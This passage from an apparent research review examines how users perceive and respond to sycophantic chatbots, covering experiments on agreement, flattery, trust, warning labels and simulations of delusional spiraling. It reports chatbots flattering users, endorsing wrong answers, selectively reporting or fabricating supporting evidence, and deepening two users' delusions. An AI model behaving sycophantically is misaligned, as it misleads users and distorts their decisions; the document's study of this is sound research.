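In the experiment that varied style, half the replies sounded neutral and machine-like, and half sounded like a close friend. The friendly style made no significant difference to whether people thought they were right or wanted to repair the relationship. Making a sycophantic chatbot sound less friendly would therefore be unlikely to make it less persuasive.

Style did affect moral trust, which agreement raised less when the wording was warm (interaction estimate −0.57). If the +0.61 in the table refers to the machine-like style, as seems likely, agreement in a warm style raised moral trust by only about 0.04. Agreement combined with warmth may look more like an attempt to please. Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, similarly found that a chatbot that adapted its opinion to the user lost trust if it also paid compliments. But warmth may instead have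 made the disagreeing chatbot seem kinder, which would also reduce the gain from agreement. The evidence is weak, because the confidence interval for the interaction runs from −1.14 almost to zero.

In the experiment that varied the stated source, Cheng and colleagues told some people that the reply came from an AI system and others that it came from a person, although GPT-4o generated every reply. People trusted the "human" adviser more, by 1.09 points for morality and 0.56 for performance, and thought the reply was better. But the label had no significant effect on how much the reply convinced them that they were right in the dispute.

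This result is a reason not to assume that distrust protects people. Someone can think less of chatbots as a group and still take a particular chatbot's agreement as evidence. However, the label only identified the adviser as a human or a chatbot. It gave people no reason to think that the adviser would have agreed with anybody, which they would need to know to discount its agreement. People who thought the adviser was more objective were also swayed more by its agreement, which suggests that beliefs about how an adviser reaches its opinion may matter more than whether it is human.

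### Students who blamed their own questions

Technical work gives users a better chance of discovering that an agreeable chatbot has misled them, because the result either works or doesn't. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to improve two faulty machine-learning programs, one that predicted people's income and one that predicted wine quality. The researchers had planted four errors in each. Every student used a highly agreeable chatbot for one program and a more corrective one for the other, with 10 to 15 minutes per task.

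Both chatbots used the same underlying model. Before either replied, another model inferred what the student misunderstood and passed this to the chatbot. The corrective chatbot tended to correct the student without further instruction, while the researchers instructed the agreeable one to be sycophantic. They did not add flattery, and in tests the two chatbots performed about equally well on open-ended questions that contained no misconception.

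With the corrective chatbot, students closed 49.3% of the gap between the faulty program's score and the best score the researchers had achieved. With the agreeable one, they closed 4.8%, which was not significantly better than leaving the program alone. They brought similar misconceptions to both chatbots and relied on both about equally often. But they spent 47.4% of their working time following unhelpful advice from the agreeable chatbot, compared with 3% for the corrective one. The agreeable chatbot also left their mistaken beliefs largely unchanged.

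Even so, the students rated the two chatbots similarly for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, though with 24 students the experiment could easily have missed a small difference. They did say that the corrective chatbot had offered more alternative ideas and that the program had improved more with it. They apparently had some sense that one session had gone better, but didn't blame the chatbot for the worse one.

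In interviews, only seven students described a difference related to agreement, while five mentioned another difference, such as formatting or depth of explanation, and 12 noticed none. Several attributed the agreeable chatbot's behaviour to their own. One thought it had offered no alternatives because they had not asked open-ended questions. Another said they had been too absorbed in the task to notice anything. A student who noticed that the agreeable chatbot "just validated my ideas" added that the way they had written their prompts might be the reason.

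Discounting works in the chatbot's favour here. If a badly worded question is enough to explain a poor answer, the student has less reason to suspect that the chatbot tends to agree with everyone. The explanation is plausible because the wording of a question does affect the answer.

Using chatbots outside the study had made one of Bo and colleagues' participants, P13, wary of agreement. P13 said that agreement "makes me take things with a grain of salt" and that they would rather have a rude chatbot. Yet P13 also blamed their worse performance with the agreeable chatbot on their own uninformed questions.

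P13 was not unusual. When the interviewer asked about chatbots outside the experiment, 12 students recalled ones that had agreed too readily. Eight of them had not identified agreement as a difference between the two chatbots they had just used. These eight knew that chatbots can agree too readily but did not recognise it in their own conversations, even after using a more corrective chatbot in the same session.

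Another student's reaction shows how correcting users can make them trust a chatbot less. The corrective chatbot accurately told this student that the income program was overfitted, meaning it matched its training examples too closely to work well on new ones. The student did not believe it, ignored the suggested fix and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability. Users who judge a chatbot by whether it confirms what they already think will find an agreeable one very reliable.

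### When extra agreement earns no extra approval

Naveed and Fain included the comparison that the experiments on personal conflicts lacked. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, and an ordinary version had no special instructions. A mildly sycophantic version led with agreement and raised concerns gently, while a strongly sycophantic one never told users they were wrong. In one study, 200 people discussed three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. In another, 198 people used one of the versions to get feedback on two emails they had written.

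People who discussed policy with the objective version gave it 3.66 out of five for treating their viewpoint with respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. The objective version also scored lower than the ordinary one on satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). But neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the ordinary one on any of these measures.

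The ordinary version was already quite agreeable. In a test where a neutral model would match the user's stated view about half the time, the ordinary version matched it 71.7% of the time, the objective version 54.8%, and the strongly sycophantic version 89.5%. People may therefore have received about as much agreement as they wanted before the researchers added any.

Approval was also largely unrelated to accuracy, changes of opinion or the quality of people's work. The first row of the table comes from a separate test without participants, in which a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer.

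| Measure | Objective | Ordinary | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers after repeated pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Discussions after which opinion changed | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Discussions after which confidence fell | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Average gain in email quality, out of five | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
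| Average number of words added to the email | 14.7 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 8.8 |

The four versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinion or in the quality of the finished emails. The objective version prompted people to add more words than the mildly sycophantic version did, but the extra words did not make the emails measurably better. (The emails were complaints about headphones and a noisy neighbour, so there may not have been much to improve.)

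People lost confidence more often after talking to the objective version than to the ordinary one. This is weaker evidence than the ratings, because the overall difference among the four versions just missed significance after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of tests. Losing confidence can also be a good outcome. Someone who learns of a sound objection to the four-day week should become a little less sure about it, and might enjoy the conversation less for that reason.

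It is unclear whether people disliked the objective version's disagreement or its manner. It was told to be direct and respectful but to skip unnecessary praise, while the sycophantic versions were told to be warm. A friendlier version with the same opinions might have scored as well as the ordinary one. Participants also could not have known that the objective version held up better under pressure, because they discussed policy with it and did not test its facts.

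### How agreement affects decisions

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) examined what people chose after talking to an agreeable chatbot, because people may like or dislike such an adviser without acting on what it tells them. Each of the 1,510 participants faced ten decisions from a set of 30, which included dividing money with a stranger, investing and estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding. The chatbot was either an ordinary one or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

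Even the ordinary chatbot was slanted, with 62% of the points it raised favouring the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann then measured the gap between the final choices of people who had started with opposite leanings. This gap should grow if agreement makes people more extreme.

Without a chatbot, the gap averaged 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot reduced it by 0.22 despite the slant. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced it by only 0.03, which is not significantly different from no change, so the extra agreement cancelled the benefit of getting advice. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen the gap.

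Participants liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it for a later conversation, though this difference was only marginally significant. For comparison, they rated GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o.

These small drops could be a mild ingratiation penalty, but a simpler explanation is that people may have rated the more sycophantic chatbot lower because it was less helpful, without wondering why it agreed. It mentioned fewer facts and gave the right answer less often. People's choices also showed no sign of a reaction against flattery. If obvious agreement had made them suspicious enough to reconsider, the more sycophantic chatbot should have moved them further from their leaning than the ordinary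 one did, but it did the opposite.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect chatbots to be agreeable and allow for it. The shop owner can illustrate how this would work. Suppose that a plan is as likely to be good as bad, and that the visitor makes a supportive remark about 75% of good plans and 55% of bad ones. An owner who knows this should put the chance that the plan is good at 58% after a supportive remark and 36% after a critical one. Supportive remarks are more common, at 65% of the total, so the owner's average belief is

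0.65 × 0.58 + 0.35 × 0.36 = 0.50

The visitor's slant therefore does not mislead the owner on average, and the remarks still carry some information. Now suppose a more agreeable visitor supports 90% of good plans and 70% of bad ones, and the owner makes only the usual allowance. Supportive remarks now make up 80% of the total, and the owner's average belief rises to 53% because the owner still discounts the support, but by too little. (These numbers are invented.)

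This account fits several of the results. When there was a right answer, people made more accurate decisions after talking to the ordinary chatbot. That chatbot also brought choices closer together among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less, as we would expect if experience teaches people how much to discount. Bo and colleagues similarly found that the agreeable chatbot did less damage to the beliefs of students who used chatbots often.

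Discounting is a reasonable explanation, but the experiment didn't test it directly. Conlon and Schwardmann did not ask participants how agreeable they expected the chatbot to be. The ordinary chatbot also devoted 38% of its points to the other side, which could have changed the minds of people who made no allowance for its agreeableness. Frequent users may simply be better at getting information out of a chatbot.

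### What users were able to notice

The five sets of experiments differ in ways that help to explain their results.

| Source | Subject | Could users see mistakes? | Did users notice the agreement? | Effect of more agreement on opinion of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro | Facts | Yes, for half of them | Many did | Trust fell compared with standard ChatGPT |
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | No | Not measured | Trust rose compared with a disapproving chatbot |
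| Bo and colleagues | Machine-learning programs | Partly, from the program's scores | 7 of 24 did | No significant difference in reliability or enjoyment |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy opinions | Hardly | Not measured | Respect and satisfaction rose compared with an objective chatbot, but not with an ordinary one |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 kinds of decision | Seldom | Not measured | Usefulness and enjoyment fell slightly compared with an ordinary chatbot |

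The effect of agreement on users' approval depended largely on which chatbot the researchers used for comparison. Users approved more of an agreeable chatbot than of one that criticised them or pressed objections on them. When the comparison was an ordinary chatbot, which already agrees a good deal, more agreement left approval unchanged or lowered it slightly. This largely resolves the apparent conflict between Cheng and colleagues and Conlon and Schwardmann over whether people prefer sycophancy, because they tested different parts of the range of agreeableness.

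The subject probably matters too. Carro's agreeable chatbot and the strongly sycophantic version that Naveed and Fain tested both had instructions never to contradict the user. People lost trust in Carro's chatbot, which confirmed their guesses about facts, but not in Naveed and Fain's, which supported their opinions on policy. An opinion about the four-day week is not plainly wrong the way a date can be, so users have less reason to be suspicious when a chatbot supports it. The experiments also used different models and measures and took place about two years apart, so this comparison is only suggestive.

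Visible results did not always lead people to suspect the chatbot. The students could see their program's scores and still blamed themselves, whereas people in Carro's experiment blamed the chatbot or its instructions. A wrong date is easy to trace to the chatbot that endorsed it, but a program can fail for many reasons, and novices are usually ready to blame their own inexperience.

None of the researchers systematically asked users why they thought the chatbot had agreed with them. The moral trust scale includes goodwill and genuineness, and the interviews with students recorded some explanations, but most of these experiments did not measure attributed motive. They therefore cannot show whether users forgave the chatbot's motive or never considered it.

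A missing penalty may therefore reflect missing detection. In the experiments on mirroring, people who detected the copying found the agent less warm and less trustworthy than the others did. A similar split among chatbot users could disappear in an average. Suppose that 29% of users notice the agreement, as in the experiment with students, and rate the chatbot one point lower because of it, while the other 71% enjoy it and rate the chatbot 0.4 points higher. The average change is

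0.71 × 0.4 − 0.29 × 1 = −0.01

The researchers would report no effect on ratings, although every user had reacted to the agreement.

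## Experiments in which users recognise or are told of the agreement

If users seldom penalise a chatbot's agreement because they seldom detect it, they should penalise it more often once they recognise it or are told of it. But awareness can take several forms. Users may notice that a chatbot keeps agreeing with them. They may also judge the agreement sycophantic, meaning excessive or meant to please. Or they may know that developers train chatbots on human approval, perhaps without having noticed anything about the reply they are reading.

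In an experiment by Sun and Ting Wang, a chatbot with instructions to take the user's side agreed with a 26-year-old man about driverless cars. He noticed the agreement and considered whether the chatbot's programming was the reason, but decided that it agreed because he was making good points.

### What makes a reply look sycophantic

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, tried to find out which features of a reply people see as sycophantic. They began with 30 statements based on dictionary definitions and earlier research, and asked people to read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and say how well each statement described the chatbot. Using factor analysis, a method that groups statements people tend to answer alike, they reduced the list to eight statements in three groups, or facets:

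- Uncritical agreement: the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, did not disagree and did not question the user's assumptions.
- Obsequiousness: it flattered the user excessively, seemed eager to please and tried to get into the user's good graces.
- Excitement: it was enthusiastic about the conversation and seemed excited to take part.

Two of the three statements about obsequiousness concern the chatbot's apparent motives, so a high score on this facet means that the reader attributed something like ingratiation to the chatbot. The statements about agreement describe only behaviour, which a reader can notice without considering its motive.

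To validate the scale, Rehani and colleagues used conversations with two kinds of chatbot, one instructed to agree and flatter and the other to challenge the user's view. The table gives average ratings out of five from two samples, of 291 and 295 people.

| Facet | Agreeable chatbot, first sample | Challenging chatbot, first sample | Agreeable chatbot, second sample | Challenging chatbot, second sample |
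|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | 4.46 | 2.70 | 4.20 | 3.01 |
| Obsequiousness | 3.82 | 2.17 | 3.64 | 2.37 |
| Excitement | 3.93 | 3.51 | 4.01 | 3.61 |

Readers rated the two chatbots differently on every facet, though the difference in excitement was modest. The second sample also confirmed that three facets fit the answers better than a single score. One measure of fit narrowly missed the usual standard until the researchers allowed for the similar wording of two statements about disagreement. Three language models rated 838 of the conversations, and the gap between the chatbots was larger in their ratings than in people's.

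These readers recognised agreement much more readily than Bo and colleagues' students, most of whom did not notice it in their own sessions. The readers were onlookers, however, and knew from the statements what to look for. Users can apparently also perceive agreement when asked about it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) used participants' perceptions to check that its agreeing, neutral and challenging chatbots behaved as intended.

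### Trust and the three facets

Rehani and colleagues also asked readers how much they trusted the chatbot, whether it could be a friend, how good its information was and whether they would use it. The table shows how these judgements correlated with each facet in the two samples. A correlation of 1 means that two ratings rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Judgement of the chatbot | Uncritical agreement | Obsequiousness | Excitement |
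|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | −0.01 and 0.02 | −0.26 and −0.34 | 0.24 and 0.25 |
| Social attraction | 0.02 and 0.05 | −0.20 and −0.27 | 0.28 and 0.31 |
| Quality of information | −0.08 and 0.00 | −0.27 and −0.33 | 0.26 and 0.26 |
| Intention to use | 0.01 and 0.07 | −0.18 and −0.23 | 0.29 and 0.32 |

Readers who saw more fawning trusted the chatbot less, liked it less and thought less of its information, but those who saw more agreement did not trust it less. The correlation between fawning and trust was moderate, at −0.34, which accounts for about 12% of the variation in trust.

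The near-zero correlation for agreement may even hide a small benefit. Agreement and obsequiousness tended to occur together, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.49, so chatbots that seemed to agree more also tended to seem more fawning. A partial correlation estimates how agreement relates to trust among chatbots that seem equally obsequious:

(r(agreement, trust) − r(agreement, obsequiousness) × r(obsequiousness, trust)) / √((1 − r(agreement, obsequiousness)²) × (1 − r(obsequiousness, trust)²))

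Calculated from the published figures, this is about 0.19 in the first sample and 0.23 in the second. So among equally fawning chatbots, readers had slightly more trust in those that seemed to agree more.

This supports the idea that fawning reduces trust and agreement alone does not, but the correlations cannot show that fawning causes distrust. The two chatbots differed about as much in agreement as in obsequiousness, so if readers had just distrusted the agreeable chatbot, agreement would probably have had a negative correlation with trust as well. Much of the link between obsequiousness and distrust therefore seems to come from readers interpreting similar conversations differently. Someone who already distrusts chatbots may see eagerness to please in what another reader considers good manners. Rehani and colleagues suggest that future experiments vary one facet at a time, which would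 help settle whether fawning causes distrust.

Onlookers may also respond to sycophancy differently from users. Overall sycophancy was unrelated to whether these readers would want to use the chatbot. But Rehani and colleagues cite *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which reports three experiments with 3,285 people, as evidence that people who talk to chatbots prefer sycophantic ones to disagreeable ones.

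### Compliments from a chatbot that changes its opinion

Sun and Wang came closer to separating tone from agreement. They had 224 Americans discuss driverless cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Every version began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. Two versions then argued only for the participant's side, while the other two kept presenting both sides. Within each pair, one version complimented the participant and the other kept a neutral tone.

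Participants rated the chatbot's authenticity by saying whether it felt artificial, seemed insincere or was pretending in order to please its users. This is also close to a measure of attributed motive. The averages are out of seven, and higher ratings mean the chatbot seemed more authentic.

| Manner | Kept giving both sides | Took the user's side |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

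A complimentary chatbot seemed less authentic when it took the user's side, while a neutral one seemed more authentic. These effects cancelled out, so on average taking the user's side did not change how authentic the chatbot seemed. Sun and Wang suggest that friendly signals add up until the behaviour starts to look strategic. Similarly, Hamilton's students seemed too blatant when they reversed their opinions to match an instructor's. A chatbot that changes sides without complimenting the user may seem to have been persuaded by the user's argument.

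The results for trust are less direct. Sun and Wang estimated that changes in authenticity lowered trust in the complimentary chatbot that took the user's side and raised trust in the neutral one. For trust in the chatbot's competence and reliability, the confidence interval for the difference between these effects barely excludes zero (−0.37 to −0.01). Compliments also made people feel more as if they were dealing with someone, and this feeling was associated with higher trust. Someone who finds a chatbot's praise insincere may therefore still trust the chatbot more because of its warmth.

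Participants rated the complimentary versions only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones, at 4.97 against 4.81. It is a little odd that such a small perceived difference reversed the effect of agreement, which is a reason for caution about the role of compliments. The finding needs repeating on other topics.

Some participants' comments show that they recognised what the chatbot was doing. Twenty-six people whose chatbot both agreed with them and complimented them were sceptical of it, nearly half of that group if the four groups were equal in size. One compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously.

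The neutral chatbot that took the user's side attracted less suspicion and may have been more effective at maintaining or strengthening users' opinions. Of the people who talked to it, 72.9% ended with their original opinion unchanged or stronger, compared with 67.9% for the complimentary version that took their side and about 60% or less for the versions that gave both sides. The comparison was exploratory, and opinions did not change significantly overall. If the pattern is real, users are most likely to accept agreement as evidence when it comes without flattery that would make them suspicious.

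### Recognising some sycophancy without losing trust

Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, also found that more agreement can at first increase trust. About 1,000 people read descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life, each followed by a chatbot's reply at one of five levels. From lowest to highest, the levels were criticism of the user's view, neutrality, polite support, strong praise and glorification of the user.

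Participants said whether they thought the chatbot was telling them what they wanted to hear, was siding with them to please them, and would probably have agreed even if they had been clearly wrong. A participant who believed the last of these would be close to treating the agreement as no evidence that they were right.

Perceived sycophancy increased with each level, as intended, but trust and perceived competence rose at first and then fell. Over part of the range, people found the more sycophantic replies more trustworthy, so noticing some wish to please does not seem to be enough to cause a penalty. The higher levels added flattery as well as agreement, so the later fall in trust may have the same cause as the distrust Rehani and colleagues' readers felt towards fawning chatbots.

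### Warning labels on a sycophantic chatbot

In all these experiments, people had to form their own opinion of the chatbot. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, told some participants about its agreement. The 2,610 participants each discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o that treated whatever they had done as reasonable. They saw either no label or one of three in a banner above the conversation. The shortest label said only that the chatbot was AI and not human. Another added that it might agree with and validate users even when they were wrong, and the longest also said that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

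The label that mentioned only AI had no significant effect on any measured outcome. The table shows the effects of the other two labels, compared with no label, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morality | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
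| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Trust fell slightly, as expected if people penalise ingratiation. A difference of 0.18 means that if one person who saw no label and one who saw the warning were picked at random, the first would trust the chatbot more about 55% of the time. Neither warning changed how much people felt that the chatbot understood, validated and cared for them. This was the experiment's closest measure to liking, and the result resembles Fogg and Nass's finding that participants enjoyed praise they knew was meaningless.

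Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change how people see a sycophantic chatbot without reducing its influence, but the contrast in their results is less sharp. The effects on people's belief that they were right (−0.08 and −0.09) are nearly as large as the effect on trust in the chatbot's performance, although only the effect on trust was statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance that effects smaller than 0.15 would be too small to matter. The confidence intervals for the effects on belief extend to −0.19 and −0.20, so a reduction slightly above that threshold remains possible. The evidence that labels have little effect on repairing the relationship is stronger, at least for the longer warning, because the confidence interval excludes an improvement as large as 0.15.

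Even at the edge of those intervals, the warnings would have removed little of the confidence that agreement can create. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this may be because sycophancy works through the feeling of being understood, which the labels left alone. They also mention the third-person effect, people's tendency to think that a bias affects others more than themselves. Another possible reason is that the label gave users no information about their own case. Someone already sure of being right can accept that the chatbot might agree with people who are wrong, and still see no reason to change their mind.

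### When people resist after a warning

Wood and Quinn, in *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (2003), combined the results of experiments in which researchers warned people that a persuasive message was coming. Some experiments measured opinions before the message arrived, and others measured them afterwards.

People who had received a warning generally resisted the message once it arrived. They also resisted in advance if the topic had immediate consequences for them. Warnings can make people think of arguments for their own view and against the message, or feel that someone is trying to take away their freedom to decide.

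On less important topics, however, people moved towards the message's position before hearing it. Wood and Quinn propose that a warning can make people worry about being gullible. Someone who expects to give in to a persuasive message can save face by agreeing first, because the message then seems not to have influenced them. In some of the earlier experiments they describe, people returned to their original opinion when they learned that the message would not be coming.

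All these messages opposed what people already thought, whereas a sycophantic chatbot supports it. A user who responds to a warning by thinking of arguments for their own opinion is doing the same thing as the chatbot. This usual defence could therefore leave the chatbot's influence intact or even add to it. Users who worry about seeming gullible can also reassure themselves that they held the opinion before the chatbot agreed with it.

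By this reasoning, warnings should work better against a chatbot that argues with the user, and they seem to. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, asked 3,208 Americans to discuss political questions with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. It argued against their initial position, or for a randomly chosen side if they were near the middle of the scale. Some participants first read that chatbots can have motives beyond accuracy, can follow instructions to persuade and may present information selectively.

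Without the warning, opinions moved about 8.4 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's position, and the warning reduced this shift by 48%. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take did not detectably reduce it further. Trust in generative AI as a whole fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which was not significant, so people seem to have resisted the argument without becoming much more suspicious of AI.

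The two experiments differ in other ways that could explain the contrast. A quarrel with a friend is more personal than housing policy, and neither of Orchinik and Rand's studies used GPT-4o. But Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Marvel and Ju in which warnings did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots produce in political discussions. A political topic is therefore probably not enough to make a warning work.

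### Pointing out tactics and teaching about AI

A warning may be more effective if it points to something in the conversation itself. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that shows users a chatbot's manipulative tactics. At the end, researchers debriefed the 238 people with the interface and the 250 without it, and asked both groups to rate the chatbot's advice again.

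The published averages and changes imply that, before the debriefing, people with the interface rated the advice's accuracy at about 3.8, compared with 4.9 for people without it. After the debriefing, the ratings were 3.15 and 3.93. Intention to rely on the advice also fell, from about 3.2 to 2.8 with the interface and from about 4.2 to 3.6 without it. Learning about the manipulation afterwards lowered average ratings in both groups, but people who had seen the tactics during the conversation remained more sceptical.

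They also became more suspicious of AI beyond the chatbot they had used. Ratings of whether AI has users' best interests at heart fell from 4.61 to 4.18 among people who had the interface, and hardly changed among the others. These ratings concern motive, and the drop suggests that vivid evidence can damage trust in AI generally where a short written warning does not. However, the experiment concerned manipulation, which is easier to resent than agreement, and it measured what people intended to do rather than what they did.

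Other researchers have tried to reduce reliance by teaching people about AI or changing how they think of it. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that AI literacy lessons helped students regulate their use of a chatbot in a science task. But Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson did not stop people from relying too heavily on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on an AI writing tool when researchers presented it as potentially having values of its own. This is fairly close to telling users about a chatbot's tendencies, although the study concerns writing help, not agreement.

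No published experiment appears to vary whether users know about approval training. Ibrahim and colleagues' labels described what the chatbot might do but gave no reason for it. Orchinik and Rand's warning mentioned motives but attributed them to instructions. Knowing about training might affect users differently from either warning. They could see the training as an excuse for the chatbot, as the Montreal listeners did with outside pressure, or as proof that the company wanted to please them. A suitable experiment would give everyone the same conversation and vary only the explanation for the agreement.

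### What an ideal user could do with the knowledge

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to examine how much it could help users, in principle, to know that a chatbot is sycophantic. The simulated user tries to work out which of two claims is true. In each round, the user states an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. When the chatbot is being sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, and may make it up. The user then revises their opinion by the rules of probability before the next round.

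The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim. A user who assumed that the chatbot was impartial very rarely became that sure when it was impartial, but did so half the time when every reply was sycophantic.

Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies and has to infer how often the chatbot is being sycophantic. This user became certain of the false claim less often but was still vulnerable, even when the chatbot could report only true evidence.

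They compare this with a result from economics about a prosecutor and a judge. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. With no further evidence, the judge convicts nobody. The prosecutor chooses a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the flagged defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, even though the judge knows exactly how the test works.

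For the informed user, though, the remaining risk must be small. People who reason correctly from a correct understanding of their source should be wrong about only one in a hundred of the things they are 99% sure of. So, averaged over the levels of sycophancy the user thinks possible, false certainty can occur in at most about 1% of conversations, compared with 50% for the naive user of a fully sycophantic chatbot. Full knowledge therefore strongly protects someone who can apply it perfectly in every round.

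A label gives real users much less information than this, and they have to apply it while describing a quarrel that upset them.

### Three predictions about awareness

Awareness of a chatbot's agreement could make people distrust all of it, even when it is correct. The effect could be narrower, so that people still like the agreement but stop treating it as evidence. Or the awareness could fade as people get absorbed in a conversation.

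The evidence for a broad loss of trust is weak. Warnings about agreement lowered trust in the chatbot a little, and Orchinik and Rand's warning did not significantly lower trust in AI. The main exception is the interface that exposed manipulation. None of these experiments shows what happens to trust in correct agreement, because Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbot agreed with every user, right or wrong. A user who trusts all agreement less after a warning is more suspicious but no better at telling good advice from bad.

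A design from misinformation research could measure this difference. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), people read one of several briefings, or none, and then rated how believable they found true and false claims. A briefing that lowers belief only in false claims has made people more discerning, while one that lowers belief in both has made them more cynical. An experiment on chatbots could make the same comparison between justified and unjustified agreement.

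The labels give the narrower prediction only partial support. People still felt understood and cared for, so the warning does not seem to have removed what they liked about the chatbot. But they did not detectably give its agreement less weight when judging whether they were right. If anything, their trust in the chatbot was easier to lower than their confidence in themselves. Sun and Wang's findings also suggest that suspicion depends more on a gushing manner than on the agreement itself. If so, users may be more suspicious of obvious agreement than of persuasive agreement.

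Judging whether awareness fades is harder because it requires measuring awareness more than once. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, the warning had little effect even though the banner stayed on the screen throughout. This looks more like a failure to apply the warning in the first place than like fading awareness. Bo and colleagues' students had similar difficulty. Twelve of the 24 recalled other chatbots agreeing too readily, but most of the group missed it in the two they had just used.

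Chandra and colleagues describe two extreme cases of delusion in chatbot users. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe during weeks of talking to a chatbot that he was trapped in a false universe. Allan Brooks came to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Transcripts show that both men eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy, but their delusions continued to deepen. Two such cases are weak evidence about ordinary users, but they show that even a specific and correct suspicion of sycophancy may not protect a user.

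Other people notice the agreement but don't mind it or see it as a reason for distrust. Chandra and colleagues note that in several studies some users became more sceptical when they detected sycophancy, while others accepted it as valid or even desirable. A second participant in Sun and Wang's experiment thought it was fine for an AI to adjust its opinion if the user had good arguments.

### Whether disagreement becomes more credible

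Knowing that chatbots tend to agree could make their disagreement more persuasive. Users would have good reason to take notice of it, just as criticism from a possible flatterer keeps nearly all its value. There is no direct test of this effect, since Ibrahim and colleagues warned only people whose chatbot agreed with them.

People who have received no warning tend to rate disagreement poorly, as the lower trust in Naveed and Fain's objective chatbot suggests, but a chatbot they trust less may still influence them. People's agreement with policy proposals fell by 0.36 points more after they discussed the proposals with the objective version than after they discussed them with the ordinary version.

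Thirteen of Sun and Wang's participants said they liked the chatbot acknowledging their opinion and also offering other viewpoints. The complimentary version that kept giving both sides seemed more authentic than the one that changed sides. A chatbot that is warm but does not give way may therefore be better able to disagree without losing the user's trust.

Whether a warning makes users trust a chatbot's objections more or less could depend on its content. A user who has read that chatbots agree too readily should find an objection more credible, because it goes against the known bias. Orchinik and Rand's participants had read that chatbots may try to persuade them, and they gave less weight to a chatbot that argued against them. Their suspicion was justified in that experiment, but a user with only a general idea that chatbots have hidden motives could dismiss an honest objection and still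 enjoy compliments.
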